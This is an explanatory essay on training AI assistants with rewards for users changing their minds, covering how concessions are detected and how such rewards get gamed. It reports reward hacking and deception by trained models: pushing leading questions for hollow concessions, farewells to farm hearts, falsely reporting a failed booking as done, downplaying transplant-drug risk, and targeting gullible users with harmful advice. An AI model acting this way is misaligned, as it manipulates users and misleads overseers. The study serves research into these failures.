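# Rewarding AI assistants for changing users' minds: how concessions are gamed, and how to detect and prevent it

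## What a belief-revision reward is meant to pay for

A belief-revision reward is a training signal that an AI assistant receives when a user appears to have changed a belief during a conversation. It is meant to encourage assistants to help people rethink their beliefs, for instance by offering a fact or an argument they had not considered. In its simplest form, a program computes the reward from the transcript alone, by looking for signs that the user has changed their mind. But people say they have changed their minds for various reasons, some of which have little to do with what they believe.

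A user mentions that she always rinses raw chicken to make it safer to eat. The assistant answers that rinsing removes few bacteria and tends to splash them around the sink, while thorough cooking kills them. She says her mother always did it. The assistant repeats the point about splashing at greater length. She types "fair enough, you've changed my mind", and the conversation ends.

She may have weighed the point about splashing, found it more convincing than her mother's habit, and dropped the belief. She may have agreed out of politeness, as people often do when someone has put effort into an answer. Or she may have wanted to end the exchange because she had dinner to cook. The transcript is the same in each case. Her closing sentence is a *concession*, which is a user's statement in the conversation that they agree, accept a point or have changed their mind.

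### Policies, rewards and training

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores rather than from examples of correct output. The model produces some behaviour, a scoring rule assigns it a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* because it is in effect a rule for choosing what to say next, given the conversation so far. Here the reward comes from a *detector*, which may be a list of phrases, a trained classifier or a second language model.

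For a transcript τ, D(τ) is 1 if the detector marks it as a revision and 0 if not. Training aims to find the policy π that maximises the expected value of D(τ) over the conversations π produces, which is the share of those conversations that the detector marks as revisions.

One common training method generates a small group of conversations from the same starting point and compares each score with the group's average. Suppose a concession scores 1, anything else scores 0, and two of four conversations about chicken end in a concession. The average is 0.5, so the algorithm raises the probability of what the assistant wrote in those two conversations and lowers it for the other two. If one user conceded after weighing the argument and the other conceded just to end the conversation, the algorithm reinforces the assistant's messages to both equally.

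### Why a developer might want one

A reward for changing users' minds is partly meant to counter flattery, since an assistant that aims to please can make users more confident in their mistakes. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado et al., 2025) defines belief entrenchment as a systematic tendency to update in favour of one's existing leanings regardless of the evidence. If someone is rational and responds only to new evidence, their present belief alone should not predict the direction of their next update. To test this, the researchers had language models reason about a question, scored the belief expressed at the start and at the end, and regressed the change on the starting belief. A positive slope means that the more a model leaned towards a claim at the start, the further it tended to move in that direction.

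They found such predictability across many models, in event forecasting, value-laden questions and judgements of academic papers. Where the correct answers were known, it was associated with lower accuracy. But the study measured the models' expressed beliefs and involved no users. He and colleagues argue from earlier work on flattery that an assistant that tries to please its users entrenches their errors. This argument is a plausible reason to want the reward, but it includes no estimate of the harm the reward would undo.

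Another motive for the reward is interest in intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong and open to revision. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026) reviews research in which people who score higher on intellectual humility tend to make more accurate judgements and to be less drawn to conspiracy beliefs. It also reports a randomised trial with 400 participants. Half had a structured conversation in which a language model introduced intellectual humility and then questioned them about applying it to their own situations; the rest had an unrelated conversation of similar length. The first group's average score on a 7-point questionnaire rose by 0.26 points, and the control group's by 0.07. About 14.5% of the first group improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 4.5%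 of the controls, and the average difference between the groups was still there after 14 days.

This result offers some hope that conversation with a model can make people more willing to reconsider, but it is weaker support for the reward itself. The participants rated their own humility after a lesson on what humility is, so some of the gain may reflect a better idea of what a humble answer looks like. Also, nobody rewarded the model for concessions. A humble person who hears a weak argument against a sound belief should keep the belief, but a belief-revision reward would give the model nothing for that conversation, just as it would for a failed one.

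### Four things that one sentence can stand for

When a user says "you've changed my mind", a developer may care about any of at least four separate facts.

**What she says.** This is the concession, and it is in the transcript.

**What she would report privately.** Suppose a researcher asks her to rate the claim "rinsing raw chicken makes it safer to eat" from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation, and the assistant can neither see nor influence her answers. Each rating is a *private report*. If she concedes in the conversation but her private report doesn't change, the concession is *unbacked*.

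A private rating is still a self-report, so it may not reflect what she believes and acts on. She may answer carelessly, try to look consistent, or sincerely endorse a claim that has no effect on her habits. What she does with the next chicken is separate evidence of whether she acts on the claim.

**Whether reasons produced the change.** She might stop rinsing because the assistant sounded confident, or because it repeated its point until the point felt familiar. Her belief would have changed, perhaps for good, without her weighing anything. *Genuine revision* means a change in belief caused by the user weighing reasons. It is narrower than lasting change, which can be objectionable in its own right.

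A user can also change their mind without conceding anything. They might argue until the last message, then stop rinsing a week later. A reward for concessions gives that conversation no credit, although it may be better than any that ended in a concession.

### Compliance, internalisation and the Asch experiments

Social psychologists have long studied the gap between stated and private agreement. Kelman (1958), in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, distinguished three processes of attitude change, which Kelman (2006) restated in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*. In compliance, a person accepts influence to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval, and the new position shows only while the influencer can observe it. In internalisation, a person accepts influence because it fits their own values, and the change shows wherever those values are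 relevant, observed or not. In identification, which falls between the two, a person adopts a view to maintain a relationship that matters to them, and holds it even in private as long as the relationship is on their mind.

In the 1958 experiment, Kelman played Black college freshmen one of four taped interviews about an aspect of the 1954 US Supreme Court decision on school segregation. The speaker came across as having power over rewards and resources, as attractive, as credible, or as none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires. The speaker could see their answers to one, they only had the speaker in mind for another, and neither was true for the last. Attitude change depended on observation when the speaker was powerful, on having the speaker in mind when the speaker was attractive, and on neither when the speaker was credible.

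The polite user in the chicken conversation is complying, in Kelman's sense. The three questionnaires also suggest that a private report may pick up identification along with internalisation if the form keeps reminding users of the assistant. Even internalisation doesn't guarantee genuine revision, because the credible speaker produced it, and people can trust a credible source without examining its reasons.

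An earlier study from Kelman's doctoral research is more troubling for a reward on concessions. Seventh-grade pupils received a message about comic books that went against their existing views, then wrote essays giving their own opinion. Some were strongly encouraged to agree with the message and promised an attractive reward, while others had much more freedom. The pressured pupils' essays agreed with the message most, but questionnaires from before and after showed the most attitude change among the freer pupils, even those whose essays had disagreed with it. These were children writing for a prize, so the result does not transfer directly to adults chatting with an assistant, but it shows that pressure can increase visible agreement while reducing real attitude change.

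Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s show how large the gap between public agreement and private belief can be. Participants had to say which of three lines matched a reference line after several actors had all given the same wrong answer aloud. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues, 2018) reports that participants followed the actors on 43% of these trials when they answered publicly and 12.5% when they answered privately, while people under no group pressure erred about 1% of the time. More than two thirds of the public agreement therefore disappeared when answers were private. The remainder suggests that some participants took the majority's answer as evidence about the lines. In another study the paper cites, the figures were 58% in public and 33% in private, so the share of agreement that is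 mere compliance varies considerably between settings.

Those comparisons were between different groups of people. Sowden and colleagues therefore had the same 21 women judge the shade of grey squares, sometimes aloud and sometimes by typing, after three actors had spoken. The same participants showed both compliance and private acceptance. So a user may concede partly because the assistant has a point and partly to be agreeable.

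People conform on matters of opinion as well as on the lengths of lines. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated Asch's experiment in Switzerland with 210 participants, each placed among five actors, and added political questions. Participants erred on 33% of the line judgements, or 25% when correct answers earned them money, and conformed on 38% of the political questions. A serious limit is that an assistant is one voice, while Asch's actors were a unanimous group. When Asch put participants against a single opponent, they stayed largely independent. The experiments establish that people can publicly agree with something they don't privately believe, but the percentages can't be used to estimate how often users do this with an assistant.

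### Reward hacking and the central problem

*Reward hacking* is scoring highly on the reward as written while failing to do what the developer meant it to encourage. The model does not have to intend this. If it happens to produce a behavior that raises the score during training, the algorithm reinforces that behavior whether or not the developer wanted it.

The central problem with a belief-revision reward is that D(τ) depends only on the transcript, and so on what the user says. It doesn't account for what she reports privately, what she does later, or how much reasons influenced her. The rate of concessions is the sum of the backed and unbacked rates, and raising either one increases the reward equally. Backed concessions are often harder to get, because they require a user who is mistaken or overconfident, an argument good enough to change her mind, and her willingness to think about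 it. An unbacked concession may require only some persistence from the assistant and a user who wants to move on. A more careful detector can help only when backed and unbacked concessions look different in the transcript.

### The nearest published systems

As of October 2026, no developer seems to have published a system trained on exactly this reward, though a company could be using one without having said so. The most similar systems are models trained to persuade.

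Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a small language model to persuade a *simulated user*, a second language model playing the person to be persuaded. A conversation scored 3 points if the simulated user accepted the proposal, 1 if it accepted on a condition, −1 if it reached no decision and −3 if it refused, with an adjustment for the quality of the persuader's strategy. The researchers also rewarded the persuader turn by turn. After each reply, they asked a copy of the simulated user, which was then discarded, three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it was more open to the proposal than before, and rewarded any rise in the probability of "yes" relative to "no".

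With a moderate weight on these hidden questions, the trained model won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios. With the weight doubled, the best version moved the hidden answers just as far but won full acceptance in only 30.0%. The simulated user's stated acceptance and its hidden answers did not move together, even though the simulation was built to connect them. Liu and colleagues warn that the turn-by-turn reward is a proxy that can diverge from their goal, which is acceptance. For a developer who wants genuine revision, stated acceptance is itself the proxy.

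*ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2025) comes closer to rewarding a change in a private report. After each turn, its simulated user rates its agreement with a claim Q, and with the opposite of Q, from 0 to 4. The agreement score is 0.5 + (rating of Q − rating of not-Q)/8, which runs from 0 to 1 and corrects for a simulated user that agrees with everything. The persuader's main reward is the change in that score, scaled by how much room the score had left to move. When human experts read 100 of the conversations and guessed the simulated user's final attitude on the five-point scale, they matched its own rating 78% of the time. That agreement is respectable, but in about one conversation in five the experts still inferred a different level from the transcript.

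Other rewards are less like a belief-revision reward. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning makes even small models markedly more persuasive. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng et al., 2026) rewards a persuader when the listener agrees to donate to charity and deducts points if the listener later changes their mind. The "belief change" reward in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) is for increases in the agent's own confidence in the correct answer, not for changes in a user's beliefs.

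Each persuasion system is given a goal in advance and has to move the listener towards it. A belief-revision reward can be earned by changing any belief in any direction, so the policy also has some influence over which belief comes up for discussion. Persuasion research cannot show how a model might use that freedom to game the reward. The rest of the evidence has to come from models trained on user feedback, where the reward is also something the user expresses, and from experiments on people, which can compare what participants say with what they privately think but usually involve no training.

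## Reading belief change from a transcript

A developer who wants to reward belief revision first has to choose how to detect it. The options range from a search for a few phrases to a questionnaire, and the more careful ones generally cost more per conversation. They also measure different things, from the words a user typed to the answer she gives when someone asks her directly.

### Key phrases

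The crudest detector checks whether the user typed phrases such as "changed my mind", "good point" or "I hadn't thought of that". It takes almost no compute to run, and a developer can always see why it flagged a conversation.

Extra rules could fix some of its mistakes, such as counting "You haven't changed my mind" or "my sister changed my mind about this years ago" as a change of belief. The typical false positive is harder to remove, because the user is sincerely conceding something smaller than the belief. People often say "good point" just before they object. Han and colleagues print a conversation in which a language model argues to a simulated user that a $15 minimum wage would raise unemployment. The simulated user replies that this "may be true in some cases" and then lists the benefits of higher wages. After three rounds, the simulated user's rating of the claim had not changed.

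A phrase list also misses users who express a change of mind in their own words, such as one who writes "huh, straight into the pan from now on".

### The delta on r/ChangeMyView

r/ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion they hold and invite others to argue against it. Someone whose view has changed replies to the responsible comment with a *delta*, typed as the symbol Δ or the command "!delta". A program called DeltaBot counts the deltas and updates a leaderboard. It is still only matching text, but users enter that text on purpose and know what it stands for, which removes most accidental matches.

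The forum's instructions, quoted by The Next Web (2019), ask any user whose view has changed to award a delta and explain why. A count of deltas may therefore include deltas from onlookers, unless the researcher filters them out. Researchers sometimes describe the delta as something only the original poster can award, as Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) do in *Change My View?*

One delta can also stand for very different amounts of change. Freeborn and colleagues distinguish full reversals, where the poster abandons the original view, from modifications, where the poster qualifies it. In a third group, which they call concessions, the poster grants a good point without fully changing their mind. (That is narrower than the usual sense here, which covers any statement of agreement.)

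Actual discussions contain all of these. *ARGUS* (Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one in which the poster called "be yourself" totally useless advice. A commenter described how hearing it again and again had finally helped them relax on dates, and the poster awarded a delta and wrote that their view had changed. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) includes a lightly edited version of another discussion, in which the poster wanted higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects. One commenter warned of resentment between departments and got a delta, with thanks for raising factors the poster had ignored, but the poster didn't withdraw the proposal. Another commenter suggested raising all teachers' pay. The poster awarded another delta and agreed that all teachers should be well paid, which modifies the proposal without clearly dropping it. A reward that counts deltas would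 be the same for each of these replies.

The delta has false negatives as well. Freeborn and colleagues expect it to understate small shifts because it is all or nothing. They also point out that people come to the forum for good-faith debate, so its users may concede more readily than most. Moderators enforce a rule requiring open-mindedness. In a reader comment on Econlib's *Change My View* (2015), one moderator listed further problems with the data: moderators remove posts at their discretion, and DeltaBot had been broken for a few weeks.

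An assistant could let users deliberately declare a change of mind by pressing a button marked "this changed my view". The main weakness would be that many users would never press it. The typical false positive would be a user who presses it to mean "interesting point".

### An experiment that counted deltas

*Can AI Change Your View?* is an extended abstract by anonymous researchers at the University of Zurich, who measured persuasion by deltas. From November 2024 to March 2025, they placed AI-written comments under 1,061 posts on r/ChangeMyView without telling the forum. For each post, language models drafted 16 replies, another model chose between them in a knockout tournament, and a semi-automated account posted the winner. Some replies drew on the post alone. Others also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from the poster's earlier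 posts. The rest came from a model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.

Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, replies based on the post alone 17%, and replies from the model fine-tuned to imitate delta-winning comments 9%. That model's lower rate may not be due to its training, because the conditions also used different underlying models. Human comments addressed directly to a post earned a delta about 3% of the time.

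These rates rest on only 478 posts, because the researchers discarded every post that someone later deleted. If posters who found the replies unconvincing were more likely to delete their posts, the true rates are lower. Alpert and Adams (2025) object in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* that the study had no controls for bots, trolls or the workings of the forum's reward system, and that some of the persuaded posters may have been language models themselves. The abstract also reports no private ratings from the posters, before or after, which is a more basic gap for anyone designing a detector.

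The deception that drew ethical objections also makes deltas harder to interpret. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. A poster moved by invented testimony may sincerely award a delta that looks exactly like one awarded for a sound argument.

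The moderators complained that the researchers had manipulated users without their consent and broken the forum's ban on AI-generated comments. The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The university formally warned the principal investigator but declined to block publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. Its ethics committee had recommended changes beforehand, but a spokesperson told 404 Media that such decisions are not legally binding.

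Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers later apologised and said they would not publish, so the figures are preliminary. They are some evidence that AI-written comments can collect deltas at a high rate, but we can't tell from them how many posters changed their minds. The deception was also avoidable. Alpert and Adams note that OpenAI ran a similar test with material from the same forum but recruited people to evaluate the replies.

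### A language model as judge

A language model that reads the whole conversation can handle negation, sarcasm and unusual wording. The developer gives it the transcript and a claim, and asks how far the user now agrees with the claim. This method measures how convinced the user seems to a reader, and requires one more model call per conversation. The typical false positive is probably a warm, thoughtful reply from someone who hasn't changed their mind.

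Han and colleagues tested this kind of reading against a simulated user's answers on a five-point scale from "disagree" to "agree". GPT-4o, which saw the conversation and the claim, picked the user's answer 39.7% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A much smaller model barely beat guessing, at 21.7%. Their own small classifier, trained on about 25,000 such cases, reached 59.6%.

The human experts did better, at 78% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, is (0.78 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or about 0.73. But the experts had an easier task, because they judged the claim under debate after the conversation had ended, while the models also had to judge related claims and read unfinished conversations. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model may be a better judge, but a developer would need to test that before relying on it.

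Scoring unfinished conversations would give the policy feedback after every turn, but early scores call for caution. Freeborn and colleagues cut discussions off at a random point and asked two Llama 3.1 models for the probability that a delta would follow. Even after the researchers rescaled the answers, the forecasts did slightly worse than a forecast that gives every discussion the average rate. This evidence is indirect, because predicting a concession is a different task from recognising one.

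### Asking for a rating

The most direct way to measure belief change is to ask users what they believe before and after the conversation. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), participants judged whether a news item was real or fake and gave their confidence from 0 to 100%. They then discussed the item with a chatbot for up to nine rounds and rated it again. Participants who started out wrong switched in 81% of conversations, and those who started out right kept their answer in 99%. Because these ratings record the user's answer to a fixed question, they can detect a change that she never mentioned in the chat.

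However, the system passed the first of these ratings to the chatbot, so they were not private. A participant who knows the assistant will see her answer may adjust it to be polite, as she might in conversation.

Ratings from people are also expensive. Rani and colleagues recruited 105 participants and got usable data from 67. They paid $8 for each 40-minute session, in which a participant discussed four items, so each conversation with ratings before and after cost about $2, not counting dropouts. Han and colleagues trained ToMAP for 200 steps on batches of 128 samples. At $2 a sample, human ratings for that run would have cost about $51,000. With a simulated user, the run took about 22 hours on five graphics cards, at about 400 seconds a step.

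### Scoring both sides of a claim

The typical false positive of a rating comes from a respondent who agrees with whatever statement is put in front of them. Language models sometimes agree with both a claim and its opposite, which is why ToMAP's agreement score S uses ratings of both the claim Q and its negation ¬Q, each from 0 to 4:

S = 0.5 + (rating of Q − rating of ¬Q)/8

A score of 0.5 means the simulated user leans neither way. The table compares S with a one-sided score, which is the rating of Q divided by 4.

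| Simulated user | Rating of Q | Rating of ¬Q | One-sided score | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Agrees with everything | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Fully persuaded | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mostly persuaded | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Mostly persuaded, with a habit of agreeing | 4 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.625 |

Suppose a neutral simulated user becomes so agreeable during the conversation that it answers "agree" to everything. The one-sided score rises from 0.50 to 1.00, and an assistant rewarded on that score would get credit for a large change of mind. S stays at 0.50 because it subtracts one rating from the other, which cancels any habit that adds the same amount to both.

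The cancellation fails at the top of the scale. In the last row, the habit should add 2 points to each rating, but the rating of Q is already 3 and can only rise to 4. S is therefore 0.625 instead of 0.75. A score of 0.5 can also mean indifference or open contradiction, so it makes sense to store both ratings as well as S.

A more serious limit is that S corrects only for a user's tendency to agree with any statement she is shown. If the assistant has argued for Q, a user who defers to it will rate Q higher and ¬Q lower, and S will rise exactly as if she had weighed the argument.

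### What ToMAP found

ToMAP trained a small language model, with 3 billion parameters, to persuade. Its training topics came from r/ChangeMyView, and GPT-4o turned each one into a pair of opposing claims. The persuader defended one claim to a simulated user who initially disagreed with it, and each side spoke three times. To help it anticipate the user's views, the persuader listed objections the user might hold, and a trained classifier estimated how strongly the user agreed with each.

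The researchers measured persuasion as the rise in S over a conversation, in percentage points, averaged over three simulated users and three collections of topics. An untrained Qwen2.5 persuader averaged 11.8 points. Reinforcement learning raised this to 14.6, and the full method raised it to 17.5. GPT-4o averaged 12.5. When the researchers started from Llama 3.2 instead of Qwen2.5, the three figures were 12.4, 21.8 and 24.4.

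The gains depended heavily on which simulated user did the rating. The researchers trained against one simulated user and tested on two others. When Phi-4 was the test user, the Qwen2.5 persuader did worse on all three collections after plain reinforcement learning than before it, and the full method only restored it to about its starting level. Some of what the persuader learned evidently worked better on the user it trained against than on users in general.

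The researchers also trained a persuader with the simulated user's actual ratings of the objections instead of the classifier's estimates, and it persuaded about as well as the one trained with the estimates. So hiding a user's ratings from an assistant may not stop it from acting on them if it can estimate them from the conversation.

### When the dialogue and the rating disagree

A model's stance within a conversation can also differ from the rating it gives when asked directly. Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil (2026), in *To Manipulate or Not*, ran 480 debates between language models about whether human activity is the main cause of climate change. In each debate, one model had no assigned position and the other argued for human causes, natural causes or neither. Each debate lasted 20 rounds, and GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite filled the two roles in every combination.

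For the direct rating, the researchers asked each model after every round to rate its agreement with the proposition from 0 to 6, in a separate call outside the debate. They calculated the in-dialogue stance from the model's replies, starting from its first rating. The stance moved one point towards the other model when the model accepted an argument, moved one point away when it rejected one, and stayed the same when it ignored one.

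The two measures matched exactly in only about a third of turns. They differed by an average of 1.5 points for the model without an assigned position and 1.4 points for its opponent. Models without an assigned position accepted 90% of the arguments they responded to, but their ratings shifted by an average of only 1.1 points from the start of a debate to the end.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring rule, because accepting one argument need not be worth a whole point. Some acceptances also involved little disagreement, since GPT-6 Luna began close to full agreement that humans are the main cause and a third of the opponents argued for that position. The study covers only one topic and two models, but it shows that a model can accept nearly every argument and still end with almost the same rating it started with. A detector that adds up accepted arguments could therefore badly overestimate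 belief change.

### What to record before training

Before training on a detector, a developer should measure its precision, recall and agreement with private reports. *Precision* is the share of flagged conversations that really contain a concession, and *recall* is the share of conversations containing a concession that the detector flags. Measuring either requires people to read a sample of conversations and label which users conceded. Several people should label each conversation, because readers disagree about such labels. When Nabhani and colleagues had seven trained students mark which forum texts contained a story, the students' agreement, corrected for chance with a multi-rater version of kappa, was only 0.40.

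A detector that seems accurate can still have poor precision if what it detects is rare. The forum data that Nabhani and colleagues use contain 11,643 deltas and 1,017,724 comments, or about one delta for every 87 comments. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the comments that changed a view and wrongly marks 5% of the others. Out of 8,700 comments, about 100 changed a view. The detector catches 90 of these and wrongly marks 430 others, so its precision is about 17%. A system that relied on it would reward nearly five mistakes for every success.

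A concession detector with perfect precision and recall will still count users who agree out of politeness as having changed their minds. The developer therefore also needs users' private reports of their beliefs from before and after a sample of conversations, and should decide in advance how large a difference between the reports counts as a change of mind.

Suppose users' private reports changed by at least that much in 100 of 1,000 conversations. The detector marks 150 conversations, including 60 of those 100. It agrees with the private reports in 870 cases, which are those 60 and the 810 where neither shows a change. That is 87% agreement, but a detector that never marked anything would reach 90%. Kappa is about 0.41 for the real detector and 0 for the one that marks nothing. The most important number for the reward is the 90 marked conversations with no matching private change, which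 are 60% of all the conversations that would be rewarded.

The developer should also note which assistant and users produced the sample, because the detector may do much worse on other kinds of conversations.

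## What training does to a detector's mistakes

A detector's measured accuracy applies to the conversations in the test sample, and training changes the conversations the assistant has. Suppose a developer tests a detector on transcripts from an untrained assistant and finds that about seven in ten of the concessions it marks have a matching change in the private reports. If she then rewards the assistant for marked concessions, training reinforces whatever tends to produce them. This includes tactics that produce concessions without a matching change, and those tactics spread fastest if they draw the most concessions. The share of marked concessions with a matching change can then fall far below seven in ten, even though the detector hasn't changed.

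Rare errors are the main worry. If the untrained assistant uses a tactic in one conversation out of fifty, the detector's mistakes on that tactic barely affect an accuracy test. But if the tactic draws concessions more often than anything else the assistant does, training can make it the usual approach.

### An invented example with three tactics

The numbers in this example are invented. An assistant that disagrees with a user can argue plainly, argue and then ask for a concession ("Have I changed your mind?"), or ask leading questions, whose wording suggests the answer ("You wouldn't want to spread bacteria around your kitchen, would you?"). The detector marks every concession and nothing else, so it never misreads the text. A change of mind is real if it also appears in the user's private report, and for simplicity every real change comes with a concession.

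| Tactic | Share before training | Concessions per 100 conversations | Real changes per 100 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain argument | 90% | 20 | 16 |
| Argument plus a request for a concession | 8% | 40 | 16 |
| Leading questions | 2% | 60 | 6 |

Before training, 100 conversations contain 0.90 × 20 + 0.08 × 40 + 0.02 × 60 = 22.4 concessions. They contain 0.90 × 16 + 0.08 × 16 + 0.02 × 6 = 15.8 real changes.

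Developers rarely train for reward alone, because a model under that pressure can drift into strange or repetitive text. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Training then looks for the mix of tactics π that maximises

Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a))

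Here a is a tactic, π₀(a) is its share before training and π(a) its share afterwards. The average reward for the tactic, r(a), is its concession rate, so 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. The number β sets the price of drifting. At the best mix, shifting a little probability from one tactic to another gains nothing, which means that r(a) − β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) has the same value for every tactic. Rearranging gives

π(a) = π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z

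A tactic that the original model never uses has a starting share π₀(a) of zero and stays at zero. This is little protection in practice, since a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any phrasing. The exponential is the multiplier that training applies to the starting share. With β = 0.1, it is about 7.4 for plain argument, 54.6 for argument plus a request and 403 for leading questions. Each extra 10 percentage points of concession rate multiplies a tactic's weight by about 2.7. Dividing by Z, the sum of the three weighted shares, makes the new shares add up to 100%. The formula does not include the real-change rates.

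Multiplying the starting shares by these factors gives 6.65, 4.37 and 8.07, which add up to 19.09. Dividing each by that total gives a new mix of about 35% plain argument, 23% argument plus a request and 42% leading questions. Concessions rise from 22.4 to 41.5 per 100 conversations, while real changes fall from 15.8 to 11.8. The next table repeats the calculation for a weaker and a stronger push. Its last column gives the share of concessions that reflect a real change.

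| β | Plain argument | Argument plus request | Leading questions | Concessions per 100 | Real changes per 100 | Concessions that are backed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 8% | 2% | 22.4 | 15.8 | 71% |
| 0.2 | 71% | 17% | 12% | 28.1 | 14.8 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 35% | 23% | 42% | 41.5 | 11.8 | 28% |
| 0.05 | 1% | 7% | 92% | 58.1 | 6.8 | 12% |

In this example, asking for a concession produces as many real changes of mind as plain argument does, but earns twice the reward for them. Leading questions reduce the number of real changes because they replace arguments that would have changed some minds.

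Before training, there are 6.6 unbacked concessions per 100 conversations. Of these, 3.6 follow plain argument, presumably because users are being polite, and only 1.1 follow leading questions. After training with β = 0.1, leading questions account for 22.8 of 29.7. A developer who studied the detector's errors only before training would probably have worried about something other than leading questions.

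The formula describes an ideal end point, and actual training runs may stop well short of it. The effect also depends on the tactics: if leading questions had produced the most real changes as well as the most concessions, training would have increased both. Lowering β increases real changes when the rates of concessions and real changes have a positive covariance across the current mix of tactics, and reduces them when the covariance is negative, as it is here from the start. A developer therefore needs to know whether the easiest ways to get a concession are also good ways to change a mind.

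### Love reactions and "bye"

Meta has observed a similar process in a commercial chatbot. Meta AI users can press and hold a reply to add a heart, called a love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict which replies would receive one. Only about 0.1% of replies do, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in their training set of a million examples.

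The classifier did very well before anyone used it as a reward. The researchers used it to score replies to the same 10,000 prompts from ten successive versions of the chat model, none of them directly optimised for hearts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes Meta had observed in how often users gave hearts when it tested those versions.

They then trained three copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, giving this classifier's reward a weight of 0 for the baseline, 0.1 for a "moderate" model and 0.3 for an "aggressive" one. All three also had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and a penalty for drifting from the original model. In a live test, each model answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. The moderate model received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the aggressive one 28% more.

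The share of replies containing the word "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% in the moderate model and 2.8% in the aggressive one. Users often give a heart as they leave, and in the classifier's training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have one. The classifier had learned a real association between warm farewells and conversations that had gone well, but a policy can say goodbye at any point. The aggressive model answered one user's gibberish with "Bye!" turn after turn, and both trained models asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% in the moderate model and 16% in the aggressive one.

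The farewells probably explain little of the increase in hearts. If replies with "bye" still got hearts at twice the average rate, about 2 extra farewells in every 100 replies would raise the overall rate of hearts by only about 2%, compared with the 28% that Han, Chen and colleagues measured. Much of the rest may come from a more cheerful tone, which was the most visible change when they read the replies. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. A cheerful tone is much harder to assess than "bye", which was easy to notice and count, because a cheerful reply that earns a heart may have served the user better or only matched what the classifier scores highly.

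This is the best evidence available from real users. In the live test, users gave more hearts, as the classifier had predicted, but the study didn't separately measure whether they were more satisfied, so it can't show how many of the extra hearts reflected greater satisfaction. For a belief-revision reward, the counterpart of "bye" would be any message that tends to come just before a concession in ordinary conversation, such as "does that clear it up?" A policy could learn to send it whether or not it had cleared anything up.

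### Learning which users to manipulate

The three-tactic example treats all users alike, but an assistant can adapt to each user. The formula then applies separately to each kind of user the assistant can recognise. Suppose leading questions work on only one user in fifty. Training makes the assistant use them more often with that user and keeps them rare with the other 49. The rarity of such users doesn't change the ideal end point of training, but it does limit how many examples the algorithm has to learn from.

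Williams, Carroll and colleagues found this kind of targeting in experiments with simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2025). They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained for safety. In each round, they collected conversations and trained the model on them, using those that simulated users rated best as positive examples and those rated worst as negative examples. The conversations covered personal problems, bookings, advice on risky choices and political questions.

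When every simulated user rewarded the wrong things, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give the assistant low ratings if it mentioned the error, and after training, it often told them the booking had succeeded.

One of the advice conversations is an especially hard case for a belief-revision reward. A simulated transplant patient who was unsure whether to skip a dose of an immunosuppressant asked if it was safe. The trained model replied that one missed dose probably wouldn't make much difference. The patient skipped it and came back delighted. The assistant did change her decision, so a private report might well have confirmed the change. But the report would not have shown that the model had left out the risk of organ rejection, or that she had decided without weighing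 that risk properly.

To test whether the assistant would target susceptible users, the researchers set up the personal-problem conversations so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The assistant could see notes about each user's history and character. After training, it behaved appropriately with most users and harmfully with the susceptible ones. In one pair of nearly identical conversations, a chef admitted that he kept shouting at his staff and his wife. The assistant praised his honesty and offered to help him explore his anger when the notes described him as independent. When they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

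Explicit notes about gullibility make susceptible users easy to identify, so the researchers also ran versions with weaker clues, in which half of the users were susceptible. Similar behaviour could emerge when the clue was an arbitrary trait, a subtle difference in the user's first message, or only the user's response to the assistant's first reply. In some of these versions, the model was slightly worse at telling the users apart.

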